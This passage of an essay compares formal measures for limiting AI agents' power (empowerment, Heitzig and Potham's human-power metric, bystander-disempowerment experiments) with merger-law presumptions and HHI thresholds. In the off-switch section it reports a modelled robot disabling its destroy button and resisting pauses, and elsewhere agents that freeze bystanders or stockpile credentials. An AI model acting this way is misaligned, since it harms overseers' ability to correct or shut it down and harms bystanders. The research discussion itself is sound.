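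Giving one person more weight can also burden another. In one example, three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 points if someone walks through it. If the first agent gives the second a weight of 0, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to go around too.

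Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may be on very different scales, so someone whose rewards run into the hundreds would outweigh someone whose rewards stay in single digits. They do not say where a realistic set of value functions would come from. Because the agent is penalized for its effects on others only when it finishes, it may also have a reason never to finish.

### Empowerment

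Empowerment does without rewards altogether. It measures, in bits, how much a person's actions influence what happens next, using a quantity from information theory called mutual information:

$$I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A)$$

H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the person did, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a woman in a hallway is equally likely to pick any of four doors, each leading to a different room. An observer who doesn't know her choice has 2 bits of uncertainty about which room she will enter. Learning her choice removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If an assistant bolts every door, she stays in the hallway whatever she tries, and her empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if a machine sends her to a random room regardless of the door she picks. All four rooms are still reachable in that case, but she has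 no influence over which one she gets. The main advantage of empowerment over reachability is that it reflects this loss of influence.

Empowerment was originally defined in 2005 as the highest value that any pattern of choices could give. Yang and colleagues instead use the value for a given pattern, which they call effective empowerment. To estimate it, they try each of a person's possible moves in turn, let everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step period, and record where the person ends up.

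The idea appeals to designers because an assistant can increase someone's empowerment without guessing what she wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies it to coding assistants. Text that a language model finds easy to predict, such as boilerplate code, involves little real choice, so the assistant is trained to write that text and leave the important design decisions to the programmer. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the measure to the agents themselves.

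Because empowerment ignores goals, it has the drawback of treating all influence as equally useful. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that empowerment can stay the same if an agent destroys one option and creates another. For example, an agent might incur no penalty for replacing a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, even if a customer wanted the sushi.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct a more extreme case in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person has four possible goals and three moves. Under one robot policy, she gets seven switches unrelated to her goals, and the robot blocks everything else. On each move she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Under the other policy, the switches do nothing, but she can reach any of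 her goals. She can reach one of four goals on one of three moves, or reach none, so there are only 13 distinguishable histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes her empowerment would give her the switches. A constraint against reducing her empowerment would let a robot block all four goals if it supplied enough switches.

Another problem is that mutual information can stay the same when controls are miswired. Suppose each of two buttons does what its label says 90 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. If someone swaps the wiring but not the labels, a person who trusts the labels never gets what she wants, but the mutual information between her goal and the outcome is still 0.9 bits.

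Empowerment is only a rough guide to whether people can get what they want, even without useless switches or crossed wires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues checked 50,000 randomly generated states in which every outcome was a possible goal, which rules out both problems. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with how well a person can attain her goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

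### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham's answer is to put goals back without asking which goal anyone has. They set out the approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised the formulas in their 2026 paper. In the later version, a goal g is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The capability of a person h to attain g from a state s is

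$$C_h(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the average is over the next state s′, assuming that the person pursues g as people actually would, with ordinary mistakes. C is therefore the probability that she attains the goal, with a discount for delay.

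Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from axioms, conditions that any sensible measure should meet. Among other things, they require C to depend only on how likely each course of events is, to equal 0 only when the person has no chance of achieving the goal, and to equal 1 only when the goal already holds. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest of the several formulas that satisfy these conditions.

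They then combine a person's capabilities into her individual power:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

If she can be sure of attaining any one of k goals, and has no chance of attaining the others, the sum is k and her power is log₂ k bits. With eight such goals she has 3 bits. The logarithm comes from an axiom that power adds up across unrelated parts of life, so a person with 3 bits at work and 2 bits at home has 5 bits. Other axioms require that renaming goals or adding an unreachable goal makes no difference, and that delaying every goal equally leaves the ranking of situations unchanged.

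An axiom that favours reliability requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two possible results not shared with the other, she has four goals with a capability of one-half each. The squared capabilities add up to 4 × ¼, or 1, so her power is 0 bits.

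Under this axiom, an agent could increase a person's measured power by making common goals slightly easier and unusual ones slightly harder, which is bad for anyone who wants something unusual. Suppose a person's capability is 0.8 for a common goal and 0.3 for an unusual one. If a robot changes these to 0.9 and 0.2, the sum of squares rises from 0.73 to 0.85, so her measured power goes up.

### Protecting the least powerful

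The next formula combines the power of everyone the agent affects:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A person with little power adds a lot to the sum, which lowers P, while a person with enormous power adds almost nothing. The main axioms are that everyone counts equally, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Another axiom is that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to an equally powerful one.

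With ξ = 1, two people who each have 1 bit add ½ each to the sum, so P is 0. If a robot takes away one person's only bit, that person adds 1 instead, and the sum exceeds 1 however powerful the other person becomes. P is then below 0, so no gain to the other person can outweigh the loss. Heitzig and Potham compare this protection to the idea of minimal individual rights.

The protection weakens quickly as the group grows. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛, or 1.25, so P rises. Heitzig and Potham show that a person's last bit is protected against any gains to k others only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For a city of a million people, ξ would have to be about 20. At that setting, a person with no power counts about a million times as much as a person with 1 bit, so almost all of the agent's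 effort would go to the people with the least power. Choosing ξ is a political decision about how far an agent may sacrifice a few people for the many.

The last formula extends P over time, with extra weight on periods of low power and on uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham mostly study robots that try to increase this long-term power, but they also describe using it as a constraint. An agent could then help its user in any way, as long as it expected long-term human power to be at least as high as if today's level continued. They warn that a constraint of this kind may be impossible to satisfy.

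### What such an agent would do

To compute these numbers, an agent needs a model of how the world responds to actions, a list of goals people might have, and a model of how people behave when pursuing each goal. In the 2025 paper, the behavioural model includes people's habits, how reliably they choose the best action, and what they expect others to do.

A robot that maximizes empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but Heitzig and Potham prove that their robot would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. Beyond that, the harm from the person's mistakes would outweigh the benefit of more choice. For similar reasons, if people give the wrong command 10 percent of the time, the robot would ask for confirmation once before obeying.

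Their treatment of off-switches is more worrying. They model a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Destroying the robot would permanently end the help it gives, which counts as a loss of human power, so in most cases it disables the destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if people would press it too often. In one calculation, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and it keeps the pause button only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. An agent that wrongly believed it was useful would have the same reason to resist shutdown, and people would need the button most in that case.

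Heitzig and Potham have tested the approach only on a very small scale. In the 2025 paper, a person in a gridworld is stuck behind a locked door, and the robot does not know where she wants to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The gridworld had only one person in it, so the experiment could not test the formula for balancing several people's interests. Heitzig and Potham ask for independent attempts to break the method.

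### When an assistant serves only one person

Yang and colleagues studied what happens to other people when nobody includes them in the objective. They define the disempowerment of a bystander B as

$$D_B=J_B(\text{reference assistant})-J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. The reference assistant acts at random. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

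Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander each move toward goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. In every layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

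| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For the two weaker assistants, the difference between the objectives could easily be chance. It is large and statistically clear for the assistants that can move any box, and largest for those that can also freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing removes the noise. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for those movements and gains little by stopping them.

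This is the most useful result in the paper because it shows that an assistant with more power over bystanders does not always do them more harm. The layouts and abilities were the same for both objectives, but only the goal-inferring assistant made heavy use of the power to freeze. Either removing that power or choosing the other objective would have prevented most of this harm, though neither would have brought the rate to zero.

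The percentages do not measure how serious the harm was, because the paper's definition counts any loss, however small. Yang and colleagues examined some of the worst layouts. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that spot.

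The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 new layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52 percent of those 106, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. A company selling these assistants would have to persuade customers to accept a worse product for the benefit of strangers, and the customers might switch to a competitor.

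### Whose options, and compared with what

The joint objective worked when there was one bystander and the assistant knew the bystander's possible moves. Yang and colleagues doubt that it would work with many bystanders. The scheduling assistant would have to consider everyone in the building, including visitors who have not arrived. Alamdari and colleagues use a distribution over value functions instead of naming people, and they would let it cover things that aren't people, such as waterways. Heitzig and Potham count every human in the agent's model of the world, so anyone missing from the model has no protection. They concede that deciding who belongs there could become difficult in very large settings.

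The choice of baseline matters just as much. The assistant did nothing to trap the bystander in the corner, so the bystander lost nothing compared with having an assistant that does nothing. Yang and colleagues counted a loss because an assistant that moves boxes at random sometimes frees the bystander by accident. The scheduling assistant raises the same difficulty. If the manager would have reserved the rooms herself, her colleagues are no worse off than they would be without the assistant, but they are probably worse off than with one that books rooms at random.

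Heitzig and Potham's constraint uses today's level of human power as its baseline, which includes whatever the robot already contributes, so switching off a helpful robot counts as a loss of human power. If the baseline were a world in which the robot had never existed, switching it off would not count as a loss, but neither would the robot taking back everything it had given people.

Philosophers disagree about whether harm needs a baseline. On a comparative account, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On a non-comparative account, it harms her if it causes a bad outcome for her. Li and Lorini's *Reasoning about Welfare-Affecting Capabilities in Concurrent Games* builds a formal logic on the non-comparative view. A constraint in the same spirit might require the agent to keep everyone above a floor, such as 1 bit. This would avoid arguments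 about what would have happened otherwise, but the agent could take a great deal from anyone well above the floor.

Li and Lorini also distinguish harm from danger. They call a group a danger to others if it has a strategy that would harm them, even if it never uses that strategy. The protein agent with its stockpile of credentials is a danger in this sense, although it has harmed nobody.

### Is behaviour easier to model than values?

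Heitzig and Potham argue for their method largely on the grounds that it requires less knowledge of people than learning their values would. People's goals change, and observers cannot reliably work them out from behaviour. The agent needs only general knowledge of the goals people might have and how people with those goals act, and Heitzig and Potham expect language models to supply much of this.

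A model of how people behave is easier to test than a model of what they care about. A researcher can ask a hundred people to find their way out of a building and count how many succeed, but has no comparable way to check a model of their values. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a related check that uses records of real interactions to compare how often people achieve their goals with how often they would do so by chance. Someone still has to record what each person was trying to do.

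But the model must also predict how people would pursue goals they have never pursued. If a woman never presses a certain button, she may not want what it does, or she may not know what it does. She has more power in the first case, but her behaviour is the same in both. The problem is worse in unfamiliar situations, where there is little past behaviour to learn from, and a capable agent is likely to create many such situations.

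An accurate model would not guarantee good behaviour either. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the assistant that rarely froze the bystander wrongly modelled it as wandering at random, when the bystander was taking the shortest path to its goal. This mistake happened to protect the bystander, but a different one might not have.

The list of goals also brings values back into the measure. Suppose a designer lists fifty lunch dishes and leaving the building as separate goals, and a person can be sure of attaining any of the 51. Her power is log₂ 51, or about 5.67 bits. She loses 0.03 bits if an agent locks the exit, but 0.97 if it removes half of the dishes. Heitzig and Potham recognize that a badly chosen or manipulated list can distort the measure, and they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The result then depends on how finely the agent's model divides the world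 into states. If the model distinguishes fifty dishes but only one way out, losing half of the dishes still counts as a greater loss than losing the exit.

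## Structural presumptions in merger law

A judge who reviews a merger has to predict what a company will do with power it does not have yet. The main American statute, section 7 of the Clayton Act, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Most challenges reach court before the deal closes, and so before the merger could have raised any prices. In 1963 the Supreme Court made the prediction easier by letting judges presume harm from market structure unless the firms rebut the presumption.

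### The Philadelphia bank merger

In United States v. Philadelphia National Bank, the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of the second and third largest commercial banks in Philadelphia. The merged bank would have held at least 30 percent of commercial banking in the city and three neighbouring counties. Hovenkamp (2026) notes in *Merger Law* that the combined share of the two largest banks would have risen from 44 to 59 percent. The Court held that a merger that gives one firm an undue share of the market and significantly raises concentration is "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially" that a judge must block it unless evidence clearly shows that harm is unlikely.

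The Court's reasons were partly practical. Congress was worried about rising concentration, and a full inquiry into the probable effects of every merger would be long and uncertain. Businesses also need to know in advance roughly which deals are lawful. Both practical reasons would appeal to someone designing a limit for AI agents, who also has to set the rule before seeing what the agents do.

The Court did not specify the smallest market share that would be too large, but it was sure that 30 percent was. According to Hovenkamp, three of the four economists it cited would have blocked any merger that created a firm with 20 percent of the market, and the fourth would have set the threshold at 25 percent. One of them, George Stigler, thought merger policy should prevent firms from becoming dominant through acquisitions, though Hovenkamp thinks he very likely changed his mind later. This preventive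 approach is the closest merger law comes to an own-power limit. Stigler's reasoning would cover a case like the protein agent with its unused credentials.

The banks also argued that a larger bank could compete with New York banks for big loans and might bring business to Philadelphia. The Court refused to let benefits in one market offset harm in another, though the banks could still defend the merger by showing that harm was unlikely. An impact penalty, by contrast, lets success at the task make up for a gain in power. Merger practice has since become a little more lenient, and firms may now argue that a merger will cut costs in the same market and that customers will share the savings.

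### Who has to prove what

The presumption moves the duty to produce evidence back and forth. Most courts follow three steps that the federal appeals court in Washington set out in United States v. Baker Hughes (1990):

1. The government defines the market and shows that the merger would make it much more concentrated.
2. The firms offer evidence that the figures give a misleading picture of the merger's probable effects.
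3. If that evidence is good enough, the government has to produce more evidence of harm.

The government keeps the burden of persuasion throughout, so if the judge is undecided at the end, the firms win. The appeals court also decided that the firms' rebuttal need not be "clear", although the 1963 opinion had required that. The stronger the government's figures, the more the firms must show.

The firms in Baker Hughes made underground drilling rigs, and they won the case. Their customers were sophisticated companies that compared bids carefully, other manufacturers could plausibly enter the market, and so few rigs were sold each year that a handful of orders could greatly change any firm's market share.

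The Supreme Court had already accepted another sort of rebuttal in United States v. General Dynamics (1974), a case about coal producers. The government relied on the companies' shares of past production. But coal companies mostly sold under long-term contracts, and one of the merging firms had already committed nearly all its reserves. The Court let the merger stand because that firm could not compete for much new business, despite its past production.

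This distinction also matters for agents. A log of the servers an agent has rented is like a record of past production, while attainable utility is more like the uncommitted reserves.

Firms that exceed a concentration threshold may still merge if they persuade a judge, so the presumption is not a hard cap. But trials are slow and expensive, and firms often abandon a deal when the government sues, so the presumption can stop mergers that a court might have allowed after a full hearing.

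### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

American agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in the market:

$$\text{HHI}=\sum_i s_i^2$$

A market with a single seller has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny sellers has an HHI close to zero. If five firms have shares of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 percent, the HHI is 900 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 225, or 2,150. If a firm with 20 percent then merges with one that has 15, 35² (1,225) replaces their separate squares (400 and 225), and the HHI rises by 600, to 2,750.

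There is a quicker way to find the increase. If the merging firms have shares a and b, then

$$(a+b)^2-a^2-b^2=2ab$$

so the increase is twice the product of the two shares, here 2 × 20 × 15. Nobody needs to know the other firms' shares to calculate it.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which European officials call the effective number of firms. In the example, this number falls from about 4.7 to 3.6.

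A merger raises the concentration index by twice the product of the two firms' market shares, so a purchase by a large firm raises it more than a purchase of the same size by a small one. A firm with half the market adds 100 points by buying a rival with 1 percent. Two firms with 7 percent each add only 98 points by merging, although that deal transfers seven times as much market share.

The agencies look at both the level of the index after the merger and how much the merger raises it. Turner's final AUP formula has no term for the agent's level of power, so an agent that is already very powerful does not face a stricter test for that reason alone.

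### American thresholds since 1982

The thresholds come from guidelines in which the agencies explain which mergers they are likely to challenge. The first edition, in 1968, measured concentration by the combined share of the four largest firms. If those four had at least 75 percent of the market, the Justice Department would ordinarily challenge a merger between two firms with as little as 4 percent each. The department switched to the HHI in 1982, and in 1992 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also reviews mergers, joined it in issuing the guidelines.

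| Guidelines | HHI after the merger | Increase in HHI | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Above 1,800 | 100 or more | A challenge is likely |
| 1992 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 | The agencies presume the merger is likely to create or strengthen market power |
| 2010 | Above 2,500 | More than 200 | The agencies presume the merger is likely to strengthen market power |
| 2023 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 | The agencies presume the merger would substantially lessen competition |
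| 2023, share test | Any level, if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market | More than 100 | The same presumption |

The merger of the 20 and 15 percent firms exceeds the thresholds in every row. For other mergers, the result depends on the year. In a market with shares of 30, 25, 15, 10, 10 and 10 percent, a merger between two of the smallest firms raises the HHI by 200 to 2,250. The agencies would have presumed harm in 1992 and 2023, but in 2010 they would only have looked closely at the deal. Economists still argue about how well any of these numbers predicts harm.

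The share test brings back the figure from the Philadelphia case, which Hovenkamp says had largely disappeared from merger analysis. It matters most in a market with one large firm and many small ones. Suppose a firm with 25 percent of a market buys one with 6 percent, and 23 other firms have 3 percent each. The HHI rises by 300 but reaches only 1,168, far below the level for a highly concentrated market in any edition of the guidelines. The 2023 presumption still applies because the merged firm has 31 percent of the market.

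Hovenkamp regards the increase in concentration as the more important half of the 1963 rule. The statute concerns mergers that "lessen" competition, so a court has to ask what the merger contributes. A firm with 60 percent of a market does not trigger the rule by staying that size.

A high score does not settle a case either. The government lost Baker Hughes even though, by its own figures, the drilling-rig merger raised the HHI from 2,878 to 4,303, far above every threshold in the table.

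### Washington and Brussels in 2026

In February 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff that the 2023 guidelines would stay in effect under the Trump administration. The changes lawyers noticed in 2026 were mostly procedural. In Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, attorneys at Paul Weiss interpret the Justice Department's narrower document requests and new model timetable as friendlier to business than the previous administration's approach. According to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, the FTC has also begun to challenge mergers only in federal court, instead of sometimes using its own in-house judge. State attorneys general have brought more challenges of their own, including one to Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*.

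The presumption rests on a 1963 Supreme Court decision, not on agency guidelines, which bind no court and which an administration can replace. The decision remains a precedent that federal agencies and states can both use, although an administration can change how often anyone invokes it.

European law has no such presumption. The European Commission, which decides on large mergers in the EU, has to show that harm is more likely than not. Its *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), the April draft of its new merger guidelines, cites a 2023 court judgment that EU merger law contains no presumption for or against a merger. The draft calls a market share of 25 to just under 40 percent "material", a share of 50 percent or more "very high", and a market with an HHI above 2,000 highly concentrated. But these are only first indicators, and no single factor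 is decisive. The Commission must also set out a theory of harm, which explains how the merger would let firms raise prices or offer less.

The European Commission has mostly used HHI figures to tell firms when a merger is probably safe. Slides on the U.S. Department of Justice website list the Commission's older thresholds. It was unlikely to object if the HHI stayed below 1,000, if it was between 1,000 and 2,000 and rose by less than 250, or if it was above 2,000 and rose by less than 150. The merger of the 20 and 15 percent firms would fall well outside these limits. It would face a presumption against it in the United States, while in Europe the Commission would still have to build its case.

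The law firm Reed Smith reports in *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* that the draft used one set of safe-harbour thresholds for all types of merger. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, wanted clearer guidance on what the thresholds would do, and points out in *European Union* (2026) that the Commission must justify any departure from guidelines it has adopted.

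The Commission adopted the final version in December 2026, and EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that it will apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. Officials had planned to clarify parts of the draft first, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*, so the final thresholds may differ from those in the April draft. The new guidelines explain when a merger that increases a company's scale can be good for competition. They also cover "killer acquisitions" for the first time, in which a company buys a young rival to shut down a product the rival is still developing. These deals may not show up in concentration figures at all, because a start-up with no sales has a market share of zero and buying it does not raise measured concentration.

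The great majority of mergers go ahead in both systems. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) puts the EU's past approval rate above 99 percent. An AUP penalty is much less selective because it also applies to harmless gains in power.

### A share of what?

Every figure so far depends on a prior decision about which products and sellers belong in the market. A firm looks more dominant than it is if the market is defined too narrowly, and less dominant if it is defined too widely.

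Widening the market lowers the HHI proportionally more than it lowers the firms' shares. Suppose a court decides that the earlier market, with shares of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15, should include a neighbouring product with equal total sales, divided among hundreds of tiny sellers. Each original share halves, so its square falls to a quarter. The HHI before the merger drops from 2,150 to about 540, and the merger adds 150 points instead of 600. The presumption no longer applies, although the firms and their customers are the same as before.

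The agencies usually test a proposed market by imagining that a single company controls all the products in it and asking whether that company could profitably raise prices by a small amount, typically 5 percent. This method dates from the 1982 guidelines. Suppose one company owned every bakery in a town and sold 1,000 loaves a day at $4 each, with costs of $3 a loaf. It would make $1,000 a day. At $4.20 it would make $1.20 a loaf, so it would need to sell at least 834 loaves to make more than before. If it lost more than 166 sales to supermarket bread, the price rise would be unprofitable, and supermarkets would belong in the market too.

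The method can go wrong when a firm has already raised its prices. In 1956 the Supreme Court considered whether du Pont had a monopoly in cellophane, of which it made about three-quarters. The Court decided that customers could switch to other flexible wrapping materials, and du Pont had less than a fifth of that wider market. Critics replied that customers will look for substitutes for almost anything once a monopolist has made it expensive enough. Economists now call this mistake the cellophane fallacy.

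Prices can't help define a market when the product is free, as in FTC v. Meta. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. This was a monopolization case under another statute, the Sherman Act, so the merger presumption did not apply. The FTC still had to prove that Meta dominated a market, and it proposed "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Under that definition, Snapchat was Meta's only sizeable rival.

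Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He found that people now use Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers, much as they use TikTok and YouTube, and that they switch to one pair when they cannot use the other. Including TikTok alone in the market was enough to defeat the FTC's case. He also held that the FTC had to show that Meta has monopoly power now, regardless of whether it had that power when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

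The FTC appealed. Meta told the appeals court in August 2026 that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others also objected to the FTC's account of competition in social media, as Law360 reported in *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. In October the FTC was still pressing the court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

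A designer who wanted to limit an agent's share of something would face the same difficulty. An agent that runs 40 of its company's 100 servers has a large share of that company's computing power and practically none of the world's. Limits in absolute units, such as dollars or hours of machine time, avoid this difficulty. But they don't show how much is left for everyone else, which is what makes market share useful.

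### Growth without mergers

Merger law applies only when one firm acquires another, or part of one. A firm that grows by attracting customers can pass any threshold in the table without triggering the presumption. For example, if one of the 20 percent firms in the five-firm market makes a better product and takes 5 points from each of three rivals, it reaches 35 percent, the same share the merged firm would have had. If the other shares are then 25, 15, 15 and 10 percent, the HHI has risen from 2,150 to 2,400, but section 7 does not apply.

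This is deliberate. In the Philadelphia case, the banks argued that they needed to merge to follow their customers to the suburbs. The Court answered that they could open new branches there, and that the law favors growth by internal expansion over growth by acquisition. In its draft, the European Commission likewise accepts that firms may gain market power legitimately through internal growth, such as by developing better products or cutting costs. Under American law, even a monopolist may keep what it won this way. A firm violates the Sherman Act's rule against monopolization only if it also gains or protects its position by improper means, such as shutting rivals out.

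Unlike merger law, an own-power limit makes no exception for internal expansion, and this is the main weakness of the analogy. AUP's final formula penalizes the order-processing agent for renting servers to fill orders faster, although this is just as clearly internal expansion as a bank opening a branch. A cap on compute would count those servers too. A limit closer to merger law would allow the rental and apply only when an agent took over something that had been independent, such as another agent or a system with its own administrators.

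The law is more lenient toward growth through sales than toward mergers, for reasons that may not hold for agents. A firm that grows by selling more usually does so because customers chose it, and its rivals are often still there to win them back. A merger removes a rival immediately, whether or not customers benefit. An agent can become more capable without anyone choosing it over an alternative, and there may be no competing agent to restrain it afterwards.

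Lenient merger review also depends on regulators being able to act later if a firm abuses its position, and the Meta case is discouraging. The FTC let the Instagram purchase through in 2012 and sued eight years later. The judge ruled five years after that, by which time TikTok had changed the market. Designers who let an agent grow freely and plan to step in once it misuses its power would also depend on being able to intervene later, and an agent may change much faster than a social network.

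## Effects-based analysis and how well each method predicts harm

Two hospitals can have large shares of the same local market and still compete for few of the same patients. Their merger would score badly on a concentration index, even though it would leave most patients with as many real alternatives as before. An economist doing effects-based analysis instead estimates where customers would go if one of the merging firms raised its prices, and uses that estimate to predict whether the merged firm would raise them.

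### Diversion and pricing pressure

When a product's price rises, some customers stop buying it. The diversion ratio is the fraction of those lost sales that go to one particular other product. If a coffee company raises its price and loses 100 sales, 20 of them to a rival's coffee, the diversion ratio to that rival's coffee is 20 percent.

Before a merger, the first firm earns nothing from the customers who switch. After it, the merged firm earns $4 on each of them, or $80 in all. That is 80 cents for every sale lost, or 8 percent of the price. Economists call this upward pricing pressure. Koh (2025), in *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers*, gives the general formula for a product j when the firm that makes it merges with firm B:

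$$\text{UPP}_j=\sum_{l\in B}(p_l-c_l)\,D_{j\to l}$$

l stands for each product that firm B sells, p is its price, c is the cost of making one more unit, and D is the diversion ratio from j to l. When prices are equal, as in the coffee example, the pressure as a percentage of the price is the diversion ratio times the profit margin, or 20% × 40% = 8%.

Pressure of 8 percent affects the firm much as a cost increase of 80 cents a bag would. Firms differ in how much of a cost increase they pass on to customers, so the price rise may not be 8 percent. How much they pass on is hard to estimate, so analysts often assume that they pass on all of it. In Koh's simulated markets, this assumption worked well under one common model of demand but predicted price rises that were too small under another. Cornerstone Research's *Selected Research and Writings of Nathan Miller* (2024) describes a similar result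 from Miller, an economist, and his coauthors, who found that pricing pressure was about as accurate as a full simulation but could understate the price rise for some shapes of demand.

Measuring diversion requires evidence of how customers switch. Without it, an analyst can assume that customers who leave a product switch to the others in proportion to market share. Two firms with a sixth of the market each would then have a diversion ratio of (1/6)/(5/6), or 20 percent. Koh shows that, under this assumption, the loss to consumers is roughly proportional to the increase in the HHI. The increase in the HHI is therefore a crude estimate of how closely two firms compete, and its accuracy depends on the assumption about switching.

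Even then, equal increases in the HHI do not mean equal harm. A merger between two firms with 10 percent each raises the index by 200 points, and so does a firm with 50 percent buying one with 2 percent. The second merger leaves unhappy customers with less of the market to switch to, so by Koh's formula it does about two-thirds more harm, assuming each firm sells one product and the merger saves no costs.

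### Cost savings as a defence

In the efficiency defence, firms argue that their merger will cut costs enough to keep prices down. American agencies accept this argument only if the firms can verify the savings and could not achieve them without merging.

In the coffee example, the merger has to cut production costs by a sixth to leave customers no worse off. Suppose it cuts the cost of both coffees from $6 to $5 a bag. The firm saves $1 a bag, but each customer who switches between its brands is now worth $5 instead of $4, so the upward pressure on the price rises to 20 percent of $5, which is also $1. The two cancel out, and the price stays at $10.

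In *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, Nocke and Whinston (2022) reviewed the evidence on whether mergers save this much and found remarkably little of it. One study of American manufacturing found that mergers increased market power but found no improvement in factory productivity. Ready-mix concrete factories became about 6 percent more productive after a nearby competitor bought them, but prices rose. Hospitals that merged within one market showed no cost savings. However, MillerCoors, a joint venture between two large brewers, greatly reduced shipping costs. Nocke and Whinston think a typical merger is unlikely to save 5 percent or more, but they want better evidence.

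Mergers that need large savings to offset their market power may also be the least likely to produce them. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026), in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely*, point out that regulators see only mergers that firms expect to be profitable. Suppose a merger costs $10 million to carry out. If the firms expect to gain $9 million from higher prices, $1 million in savings is enough to make it worthwhile. If they expect only $1 million from higher prices, they need $9 million in savings. Among proposed mergers, high market power therefore tends to go with low savings, even if the two are unrelated among all possible mergers. A policy that set a higher hurdle for proposing a merger would strengthen this pattern.

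This is a good reason to be sceptical of the efficiency defence when a merger creates a lot of market power. But it does not prove any particular claim false, and some firms that claim large savings will achieve them.

### How a merger simulation works

A merger simulation predicts prices for a whole market. The economist first uses past sales to estimate how demand for each product responds to its own price and the others' prices. She then assumes that each firm already charges its most profitable prices, and works out the costs that would make those prices the best choice. Finally, she puts the merging firms' products under one owner and calculates new prices that no firm would want to change. She can also lower the merged firm's costs in the model to find how large a saving would protect consumers.

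This requires prices and quantities for each product, preferably from many places and periods. It also requires assumptions about how firms compete. A standard simulation assumes that rivals set prices independently, that no new firms enter the market, and that existing firms don't redesign their products.

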